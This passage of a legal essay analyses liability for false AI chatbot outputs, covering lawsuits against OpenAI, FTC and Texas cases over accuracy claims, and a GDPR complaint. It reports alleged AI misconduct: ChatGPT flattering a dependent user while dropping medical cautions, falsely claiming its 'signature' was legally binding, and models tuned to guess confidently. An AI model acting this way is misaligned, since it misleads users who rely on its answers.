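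Most of the OpenAI statements quoted in the complaint are about safety. OpenAI said that it was "increasingly cautious" in releasing models, that it trained them to be "useful and safe", and that the system would refuse to give an answer that risked spreading disinformation and harm. In August 2024 it said that more than a hundred outside experts, in fields including healthcare, had helped test GPT-4o, and that such models "can widen access to health-related information". The last statement comes closest to an accuracy claim, though not very close, since wider access to information doesn't imply that the information is right.

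The complaint also quotes OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026. Winters followed the advice six months before the launch, so he cannot have relied on that promotion. The complaint also does not allege that he had read any of the earlier statements. This may be why it contains no claim for negligent misrepresentation or breach of express warranty.

The Winters lawsuit relies on product liability, negligence, privacy and the rules against practising medicine without a licence. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers about ChatGPT's reliability. California requires plaintiffs in such consumer claims to have relied on the deception, but its supreme court held in 2009 that victims of a long advertising campaign need not identify each advertisement. Winters may have to argue that OpenAI's many statements amounted to such a campaign.

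His argument about ChatGPT's own words is more direct. He says its early answers told him to consult a healthcare provider, and that these reminders became rarer as he came to depend on it. That left the footer, which the complaint calls a "small, meager label". He argues that an adequate warning would have covered medical advice specifically. A vendor will have trouble defending a general footer as sufficient if its product once gave a more specific warning and then stopped.

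According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. A spokesperson pointed to the terms of service and said newer models were better at recognising when someone needed a doctor. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* contrasts this response with OpenAI inviting users to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health.

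OpenAI can also use parts of the complaint in its defence. Relatives and church members had urged Winters to get medical help, and his wife is a registered nurse. His lawyers present this as proof of how strongly the chatbot influenced him, but it is also evidence that his reliance was unreasonable. OpenAI may dispute causation too. The emergency crew who examined him in June 2025 thought his condition was stable, and doctors later said that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, the delay in seeking treatment may have mattered more than the hours in the recliner.

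ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a randomised study that shows how hard it would be to write an honest accuracy claim for a medical chatbot. Chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when researchers gave them the full clinical details. But when more than 1,200 people used chatbots to work through such cases, those users chose the right course of action less than half the time, often because they left out symptoms and the chatbot didn't prompt for them. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 94% as the model's accuracy, but patients would probably assume the chatbot would be that accurate when they used it themselves.

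ArentFox Schiff also reports that the court has grouped the case with other suits as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". No ruling on Winters's claims appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so his account remains an allegation.

### The suits over legal guidance

A case filed two weeks earlier tests the advertising claims more directly. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes *Craddock v. OpenAI*, which the owner of a bridal design business filed in a California federal court. She bought a premium subscription in 2025 and used ChatGPT to draft confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. She alleges that the agreements were "incomplete, inconsistent, or insufficiently qualified" and left her designs exposed.

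Her complaint includes negligent misrepresentation, along with intentional misrepresentation, failure to warn, consumer-protection claims and breach of contract. She alleges that OpenAI represented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant that could give reliable advice and draft usable documents. In the passages quoted in the report, she identifies no accuracy figure or specific promise. She relies on OpenAI's "presentation of ChatGPT as an assistant", the sale of the subscription, and the authoritative first-person style of ChatGPT's answers.

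The word "assistant" is a weak basis for a promise of accuracy, since human assistants make mistakes and their employers check their work. The user's stronger argument is that OpenAI sold the subscription knowing that people would use it to draft documents.

She also says that during a five-hour conversation, she questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness and had it "sign" contracts promising to tell the truth. It told her its electronic signature was legally binding. She wants the court to enforce those contracts against OpenAI. *Moffatt* offers some support, since the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said. But an agent's power to bind a company must normally come from something the company has said or done, and an agent cannot create it just by claiming to have it. Her demand for a contract also suggests she already doubted the answers, which weakens any claim that she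 reasonably relied on later ones.

The loss may also be hard to prove. The complaint refers to "commercial risk and delay", and the report mentions no manufacturer that copied her designs. OpenAI could not be reached for comment, and there seem to be no reports of a ruling.

OpenAI's arguments in other lawsuits suggest how it may respond to these claims. When the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued for wrongful death, OpenAI cited its terms, under which use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" (Stocktwits, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

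The insurer Nippon Life, a third party, has also sued OpenAI over legal advice from ChatGPT. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes Nippon Life's allegation that ChatGPT led a woman who had settled a disability claim to bring a frivolous lawsuit against the insurer. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. It cannot claim to have relied on the advice itself, only to have paid to deal with the results. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to end the case, arguing that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT.

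### Books, charts and chatbots

Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted by Daily Journal, asks whether AI models are "more like libraries with information or more like active advisors". A similar question arises in product liability because American courts have treated false information differently depending on its form.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them, holding that product liability covers physical objects, such as a book's paper and binding, but not the ideas inside. A publisher also has no duty to check that its books are accurate, though it can choose to take on that duty. The court worried that liability without fault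 would discourage people from sharing ideas.

Ten years earlier, in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same court had treated an aeronautical chart as a defective product. An airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964, killing all 29 people on board. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in views that appeared to use the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. Every figure on the chart was correct. The defect was in the graphics, which were supposed to let a pilot understand those figures at a glance.

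The *Winter* court reconciled the cases by comparing a chart to a compass, which pilots also use as a technical tool, and the mushroom encyclopedia to a book about using a compass. The court added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result for which it was designed.

Like the encyclopedia, a chatbot's answer is prose and can discuss any subject, and strict liability for every false sentence could make vendors withhold much useful information. But Putnam published another person's work, while the vendor's own system writes the answer. People also use some answers much as a pilot uses a chart. Someone who asks for a filing deadline or a drug dose wants one correct figure and will probably act on it immediately.

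The best comparison therefore depends on what the vendor built and sold the system to do. If a tool advertised as finding real legal citations invents one, it has failed to produce its intended result, much like the software described in *Winter*. A general chatbot that gives poor business advice is closer to the book in that case, and negligent misrepresentation suits it better than strict product liability. Under either approach, a vendor's marketing can hurt it in court. The marketing helps establish what result the software was designed to produce, and a vendor that says it checks its answers may have taken on the duty that Putnam did not have.

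*Jeppesen* also suggests that a layout can be defective even when the text is accurate. A chatbot has a similar problem when it puts a link after a claim that the linked page does not support.

A Florida federal court made a similar distinction in 2025, in a case over a teenager's death. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the court let a claim against Character.AI proceed because the app could be a product and the claim concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. This helps explain why Winters's lawyers write so much about memory, flattery and missing safeguards. A claim that ChatGPT's medical advice was simply wrong would be much more like *Winter*.

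### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle several of these questions by statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would make every AI system a "covered product" and let people sue its developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Users would no longer have to show that a hosted chatbot counts as goods.

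The bill defines an express warranty as "any material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" relating to the product. A claimant would have to prove that the developer made the warranty, that the product did not conform to it, and that this caused harm. The text does not require the claimant to have bought the product, relied on the warranty or even seen it, and it counts financial and reputational injury as harm. A literal reading could let the hypothetical applicant sue over a false accuracy figure in an advertisement that only the employer saw. "Answers you can trust" might still be too vague to qualify, because a court could read "positive" to mean definite.

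The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive users' rights, block access to a court or "unreasonably" limit liability for the harms the bill covers. Courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable, and a cap of 12 months' fees would be an obvious one to test. The bill does not prohibit accuracy warnings, and a footer could count as evidence that the developer had warned users adequately. But the warning would have to give an ordinary user enough information about foreseeable risks and safe use, and "AI can make mistakes" gives very little about either.

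The bill gives deployers more protection. They would be liable as developers mainly if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and a court could often dismiss them from the case if the developer was available to pay. But the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so a customer misled by a company's chatbot might still have an ordinary negligent misrepresentation claim against the company, as Moffatt did in Canada.

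The AI LEAD Act's chances in this Congress look poor. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill only as introduced, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then. If it did pass, it would apply to any lawsuit filed from then on, even if the harm had happened years earlier. Its approach also appears in a February 2026 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), which would let people sue AI developers over broken express warranties.

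## How regulators police accuracy claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can act against a deceptive slogan or advertised error rate without proving that anyone relied on it or lost money. Its authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A user who sues over a false answer usually has to prove both reliance and a loss.

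### The test for deception

According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, an advertisement is deceptive if it contains a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning important to a consumer's decision to buy or use the product. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertisement injured anyone or that the advertiser meant to deceive, according to a legal outline published by NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers.

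The reasonable consumer standard resembles the reasonable reader standard in defamation law, but the two apply to different statements. In the hypothetical case, a defamation court would ask how a reader understood the statement that the applicant had a fraud conviction, while the FTC would ask how a customer understood the marketing claim "answers you can trust".

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1984, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for any testable claim before they publish it (BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*). The reasoning is that consumers take an objective claim to mean that the advertiser has evidence for it. A vendor that advertises a guess that its product is 98% accurate has therefore misled its customers about what it knew, even if the guess turns out to be right.

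How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the kind of product and claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A claim of a low error rate needs far better support for AI-generated hospital notes than for AI-generated recipes. If an advertisement refers to a particular test, the advertiser must have that test.

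The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, so accurate fine print does not make up for a misleading headline. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed cheques for $3.50. Anyone who deposited one signed up for a paid internet service, as the fine print on the back explained. The company billed about 225,000 people and businesses, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. The Ninth Circuit held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was true.

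The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" does even less to correct a false accuracy figure. A customer who reads it beside "98% accurate" will conclude that the product makes mistakes 2% of the time, the same error rate the advertisement implies. To change that impression, the vendor would have to give the real rate next to the claim, or remove the claim.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold online help with consumer and legal problems for $36 every two months. The FTC's *Complaint*, issued in January 2025, quotes advertisements for "the world's first robot lawyer" and its "ironclad" demand letters. The company's website also quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as saying the robot lawyer's abilities were "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's site for young contributors.

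The FTC read "robot lawyer" together with DoNotPay's descriptions of particular features, and found an implied claim that the service worked like a human lawyer. Under that reading, the service applied the law to each subscriber's facts and used legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed deadlines. "Robot lawyer" might pass for puffery on its own, but the implied claim could be tested, and DoNotPay had not tested it. According to the complaint, employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. A subscriber suing over an assault could describe it only in a short phrase. Anyone who typed in further questions got the same irrelevant reply about updating their profile, followed by a half-page letter.

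The first count alleges that these claims were false, misleading *or* unsubstantiated. A lack of evidence for them was therefore enough, and the FTC did not have to show that a human lawyer would have written a better letter. The second count alleges false claims, including a promise to check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, about what 890 subscribers would pay in a year, and to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company must have reliable evidence before it claims that its service performs like a lawyer or makes other claims about performance. It must keep any tests and customer complaints that cast doubt on its claims. The order lasts 20 years. All five commissioners approved the settlement, in which DoNotPay "neither admits nor denies"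 the allegations (FTC, 2025).

DoNotPay's $193,000 payment was small partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court also ended the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money through the federal courts. A company that violates an existing FTC order, however, faces civil penalties. That risk may matter more to DoNotPay than the payment, since the company kept using the phrase "robot lawyer" after telling California's state bar that it would stop.

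DoNotPay's technology included a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but the FTC did not charge OpenAI in this case. The agency held the deployer, DoNotPay, responsible for that company's own advertisements.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a detector that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written something. According to the FTC's 2025 analysis in the Federal Register, the company advertised accuracy of over 98% "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT. Workado could at least argue that the detector worked, but only on one kind of text. The detector classified text rather than generating it, so its errors were not hallucinations, but the accuracy claim raises the same issue.

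The company said it had developed the detector using material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing. In independent testing on general-purpose content, the detector did barely better than chance. It was right 53% of the time, according to the FTC's announcement of the proposed settlement.

The August 2025 final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable evidence" (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, 2025). Workado also had to notify customers, but it paid nothing and did not admit the allegations.

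Other vendors could easily make the same mistake by testing a product on one kind of task and advertising the result as if it applied to every kind.

A wrong result from Workado's detector is also a false statement about a writer. Suppose a teacher ran it on 100 essays that students had written themselves. If it was equally accurate on human and AI text, it would wrongly label two essays as AI-written at 98% accuracy, and 47 at 53% accuracy. Those students are in much the same position as the hypothetical applicant. The order may lead fewer teachers to trust the next detector, but it does nothing for a student whom a teacher has already accused of cheating.

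### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

A state brought the case closest to this subject, against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting summaries of hospital patients' care. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the company's promise to write clinical notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Pieces advertised two equal limits on errors, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000.

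A rate that low is hard to prove. If Pieces counted errors per summary, and reviewers found no severe error in n summaries, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000 only when:

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires about 300,000 summaries. At two minutes each, checking them would take 10,000 hours. Pieces had enough summaries to check, having generated more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It could have used software to check them, but then the figure would depend on how many errors the software missed. The figure would also mean something quite different if Pieces had counted errors per sentence or defined "severe" very narrowly.

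In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces and called the company's error rates "likely inaccurate". His office does not appear to have published its own estimate, so there is much less public evidence than in the two FTC cases. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate (Healthcare Dive). It also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release.

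The settlement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance", requires Pieces to explain clearly what such figures mean if it advertises them, or to have an independent auditor substantiate them. It runs for five years, although Pieces can ask Texas to end it after one (HIPAA Journal). It involved no payment, even though Texas law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024).

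Requiring a definition was sensible, because a hospital cannot judge a "severe hallucination rate" without knowing what counts as severe. But a clearly defined figure can still be false, and Pieces could choose to publish a definition without hiring an auditor.

### Why the person described gets nothing

In all three cases the legal wrong was the advertisement, so neither the FTC nor Texas had to prove that a product had made a false statement about anyone, and no patient, opposing litigant or accused student had to come forward. This makes enforcement much easier than a defamation suit, but any money or notices go to customers, not to the people the false outputs were about.

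The vendor in the hypothetical case could also satisfy a regulator without improving its product. If it deleted "answers you can trust" and advertised nothing about accuracy, a regulator would have very little basis for a deception case, even if the chatbot kept inventing convictions. The chatbot's links and confident wording might still imply that its answers were reliable, but none of these three cases relied on that theory.

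The FTC's power over *unfair* practices fits the applicant's problem better. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. An employer can avoid harm by checking the AI's answer, but an applicant who never sees the answer cannot. In 2023 the FTC used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for five years, though the settlement paid the shoppers nothing. Those shoppers were Rite Aid's customers, and the FTC would have to stretch the theory to protect someone who isn't the vendor's customer. The agency has also since become more cautious about acting against AI tools over harm they might do.

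### The Rytr reversal

The FTC showed that caution in December 2025, when it cancelled an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The original complaint alleged that Rytr's tool for writing product reviews added specific details the user had never supplied, which amounts to fabrication. The order had banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. By then the FTC had two commissioners, including its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the Rytr case in 2024. They concluded that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding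 Back Innovation* (2025) quotes their view that it was wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

The reversal does little to protect a vendor that advertises a false accuracy figure. Rytr's case concerned what users might do with the reviews its tool generated, and when the FTC cancelled the order, it said it would still pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). It had also finalised the Workado order a month after the White House published the Action Plan. In September 2026, Ferguson warned AI companies that people, not their tools, would be accountable for "rogue" AI (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*).

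### The proposed policy on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. A December 2025 executive order had instructed the agency to write one. Both commissioners voted to publish the proposal (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's AI accuracy policy statement starts from the premise that AI companies have for years told consumers, directly or by implication, that their products aim to give the best answer they can within technical limits, and it quotes the companies' marketing as evidence. A company that secretly steers its model away from a correct answer to serve another objective would therefore be deceiving its users. The statement does not target ordinary hallucinations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that an error caused by technical limits would not, on its own,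 raise a problem under Section 5.

The proposal treats a vendor's marketing as a promise about the vendor's aims and covers less about how often the vendor achieves them. If the hypothetical vendor tried to make its chatbot accurate, a criminal conviction invented by the chatbot would not break that promise. Advertising a false accuracy rate would still be deceptive under the older rules the FTC applied to Workado.

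An error can be hard to distinguish from an undisclosed objective. Training a model on human ratings that reward confident answers is arguably a choice to put users' satisfaction ahead of accuracy. The FTC's examples are mostly ideological, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the agency's theory as covering "undisclosed ideological or other objectives". A broad reading of that phrase could cover a vendor that knowingly tuned its model to guess.

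The passages on disclosure are useful whatever happens to the rest. Under them, a company may put another objective first if it tells users clearly, but it cannot bury this in its terms of service or show it once and then move it to fine print. The further the product departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. It must change the impression users would otherwise have, and a standard footer probably would not.

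The FTC assumes that consumers reasonably look to these products for accurate answers, which is in some tension with OpenAI's argument about warnings in *Walters*. The FTC is applying a different law to different statements, and its view does not bind a court in a defamation case, but a future plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what the public expects.

Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC's AI policy proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Writing for the digital-rights group EFF, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". That objection is strong where the FTC would have to decide which answer to a political question is correct, but much weaker against a numerical claim like Workado's, which anyone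 can test. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, told the FTC that the proposal rightly reaffirmed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, and cited DoNotPay and Workado as examples.

The public could comment until July 31, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law.

### State attorneys general and private suits

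Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation. States also have reasons to act when federal priorities change. In August 2025, Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. That December, a bipartisan group of attorneys general warned OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies in a letter that false or misleading chatbot outputs might break state law. The letter goes further than the Pieces settlement because it covers the outputs themselves, but no court has tested that interpretation of the law.

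The FTC's proposal may restrict some of this work. It singles out Colorado's AI law, which can make companies liable for discriminatory results. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, 2026). The FTC argues that a company that alters correct outputs to comply with the law could be deceiving consumers, and that federal law prevails where the two conflict. An ordinary state case over a false accuracy rate would not create this conflict, because state and federal law both prohibit such false claims.

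Private claimants cannot sue under the FTC Act. They can often sue under the state laws, but must meet requirements such as California's rule that users show reliance. Texas lets consumers sue if they relied on the deception and it harmed them, but excludes businesses with assets of $25 million or more. Many hospitals are that large, so some of Pieces' customers probably could not have sued under the law the attorney general used.

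A business that loses sales or reputation because of a rival's false advertising can also sue under the federal Lanham Act. A legal research company could use it against a rival that advertised an invented accuracy figure. Consumers cannot use it, and neither could the job applicant, whose injury has nothing to do with competition between AI vendors.

### Accuracy under European data-protection law

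European law gives people a claim over false AI statements about them, however the product was advertised. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever is responsible for it must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can demand a correction, complain to a regulator free of charge, and sue for compensation, including for distress. Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

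Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely described him as a convicted murderer, alongside true details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority under the GDPR, which Norway also applies. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model.

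Holmen would have had trouble suing for defamation in the United States, because he had typed the question himself and would have needed evidence that someone else received the same answer. The GDPR does not require that evidence, or proof that OpenAI promised accuracy or that anyone believed the output.

OpenAI responded that it was still reviewing the complaint and researching ways to reduce hallucinations. It added that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT that lacked web search. The group noyb acknowledged that search had since stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but argued that the false information might remain in the model.

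noyb also rejected the idea that a small disclaimer could satisfy the accuracy rule. European regulators had already said much the same. In a May 2024 report, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, noted that users were likely to take ChatGPT's output as factually accurate, including statements about people. It considered warnings helpful, but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

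Not every hallucination violates the GDPR. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose for which a company uses the data, and the company must take reasonable steps, not achieve perfect results. A vendor could argue that its system exists to generate plausible text and that no reasonable step would eliminate every error. Britain's data regulator, which applies a very similar law, said in a 2024 consultation that a tool for writing fiction needs less accuracy than one that people use for information. Product framing therefore matters in data-protection law too, because a vendor that sells its chatbot as a source of answers will find it hard to claim that accuracy was never the purpose.

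Regulators also disagree about what a vendor must correct. In 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model does not itself store personal data, so the rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. On that view, a filter that reliably blocked the accusation might be enough. noyb wants OpenAI to change the model as well. In an earlier complaint, noyb reported that OpenAI had refused to correct a public figure's date of birth and had said it could not block the date without also blocking other information about him.

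The Austrian authority passed that earlier complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European office. noyb tried to avoid another transfer by directing Holmen's complaint at OpenAI's American company. No decision on his complaint appears to have been published by early December 2026.

If the GDPR applied, the hypothetical applicant could ask the vendor what data it held about them. But if the chatbot invents a conviction only when an employer asks, the conviction may not be in any file the vendor thinks to search.

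## Whether accuracy claims set the care owed to people who never saw them

The applicant in the hypothetical case never saw the words "answers you can trust", so the vendor promised the applicant nothing. But the employer did see them, and the applicant lost a job because the employer trusted an answer. The applicant's lawyer might therefore try to turn the vendor's advertising into an obligation to the applicant:

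1. A vendor that advertises its product as reliable invites users to rely on its outputs.
2. A fabricated output harms the person described because users rely on it.
3. Anyone who invites reliance must take matching care towards the people who will foreseeably suffer if that reliance is misplaced.
4. Therefore, a vendor's accuracy claims set the standard of care it owes to the people its product describes.

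The argument has some moral appeal, since it holds vendors to a standard they chose themselves. No court appears to have accepted it in a case about AI output. Its third step assumes that the vendor owes the applicant a duty of care and that the vendor's advertising sets the standard. Courts have imposed duties towards strangers in several comparable situations, but have usually measured the required care by something other than advertising.

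### How a false error rate makes an accusation believable

Suppose a vendor advertises that its chatbot fabricates one accusation per 100,000 answers, when the real rate is one per 1,000. Over a million answers, the chatbot fabricates 1,000 accusations instead of the advertised 10. Suppose another 1,000 of those answers correctly report real misconduct. A user who believes the advertisement will expect 1,000 true accusations for every 10 false ones, and will treat any accusation as 99% likely to be true when the real chance is 50%.

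Many employers would reject someone based on a result they believed was 99% accurate, but would hesitate if they thought it was no more accurate than a coin toss. In this example, the false figure accounts for much of the employer's confidence, so the first two steps of the argument hold.

The arguments for letting accuracy claims set the care owed are weaker when the vendor has only a slogan. "Answers you can trust" gives the employer no figure to calculate with, and people have other reasons to believe a chatbot, such as its confident tone or its earlier correct answers. In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a passage praising AI had no detectable effect on trust. If the employer would have believed the accusation anyway, the advertising did not cause the applicant's loss.

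### Duties that cover only physical harm

Four sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* come close to the third step of the argument.

| Section | What the defendant did | Who can sue | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | Took on a service needed to protect the person receiving it | The person receiving the service | Physical |
| 324A | Took on a service for one person that was needed to protect another | The other person | Physical |
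| 311 | Carelessly gave someone false information | The recipient, or others whom the defendant should expect the recipient's actions to endanger | Physical |
| 402B | Sold goods and misrepresented them to the public | A consumer of the goods | Physical |

The applicant's claim fails under the last column because the applicant lost a job and a good name. In *Long v. Niles Co* (2010), the Massachusetts District Court Appellate Division explained the limit in section 323 as a way to avoid punishing, and so discouraging, people who do good deeds they had no obligation to do. That reason hardly applies to a vendor that charges for subscriptions. The court also said that American law is generally reluctant to allow negligence suits over purely financial losses, and this broader reason does apply to the vendor.

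*Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract*, a 2011 draft article, illustrates that reluctance with an early case of automated error. Google's search engine misdated a news story, and people traded on it without checking. The article concludes that nobody was legally liable for the losses, but that equally widespread physical harm from similar carelessness would have led to mass litigation.

Section 324A would help the applicant if it covered lost jobs. Suppose the vendor had advertised that it checks every criminal allegation against court records. The applicant would have to show that the vendor did this carelessly and also prove one of three further facts listed in the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS* (2003): the carelessness increased the risk, the vendor had taken over a duty someone else owed the applicant, or the harm came from reliance on the vendor's undertaking.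 The applicant could prove reliance if the employer had skipped its own check because the vendor promised one.

A slogan or a company's internal plan would probably not count as an undertaking. In the Kansas Courts' *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream* (2003), the plaintiffs encountered a tornado on their way home from a shop. The court held that the shop's emergency plan was not an undertaking to give customers weather reports and shelter. By the same reasoning, a vendor's internal accuracy target would be useful evidence but not enough on its own to create a duty to strangers.

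Section 402B is the only one of the four that imposes liability even when the seller was not careless. An injured consumer can recover without having bought the goods or known of the misrepresentation, as long as the buyer relied on it and passed the goods on. But the section leaves open whether people who never used the goods can sue. It also covers only goods, and a hosted chatbot may not qualify.

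### The *Good Housekeeping* seal

In March 1966, a Californian bought a pair of shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. She slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The magazine had told readers, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". She sued its publisher, Hearst, alleging that the company had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

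In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), the California Court of Appeal let Hanberry's claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead. Hearst had no contract with her, but it had accepted money for the use of a seal meant to persuade people to buy, so it owed "ordinary care" to buyers who relied on the seal. The court also held that the seal's promise of a replacement or refund for defective products did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury.

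*Hanberry* is the best precedent for deriving a duty from an accuracy claim, but it does not cover the applicant. The court's reasoning depends on the buyer's reliance as well as the physical injury. A friend who borrowed the shoes without seeing the seal and then slipped would have needed a different argument. Courts have not extended the decision much since. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987; a different Walters), the California Court of Appeal called *Hanberry* the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine.

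The duty in *Hanberry* was also narrower than the one the applicant needs. Hearst had to take care in issuing its seal, which it could have done by testing the shoes and withholding approval, but it did not have to make the shoes less slippery. Likewise, a vendor could meet a duty of care over its advertising by measuring and publishing its chatbot's actual error rate, even if the chatbot still fabricated 1,000 accusations in every million answers.

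The court refused to let the buyer sue for breach of warranty or under strict liability. It said the seal implied, at most, that Hearst had examined samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory. In the court's view, a flaw in a single pair should not make Hearst liable. An accuracy rate is similar, since one fabricated answer does not prove it false. But the court's reasons protect a chatbot vendor less, because the vendor makes its product and Hearst did not make the shoes.

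### When someone else did the relying

A later California case removed one obstacle for people who never saw the misleading statement. A student alleged that a school administrator had sexually assaulted her. Officials in his former districts allegedly knew of complaints about his conduct with students but recommended him "without reservation", or in similar terms, in letters she had not read.

In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997), the California Supreme Court adopted section 311 for such cases. The student did not have to show that she had relied on the letters, because the school that hired him had relied on them. This matches the second step of the applicant's argument, in which the employer believes the false information and someone else suffers.

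But the court limited the duty to misrepresentations that create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury. Without physical injury or a special relationship, it said, "the policy favoring free and open communication with prospective employers should prevail". This limit is hard to avoid in the applicant's case, which also concerns information given to a prospective employer. Workers can still sue for defamation if a former employer gives a false and damaging reference.

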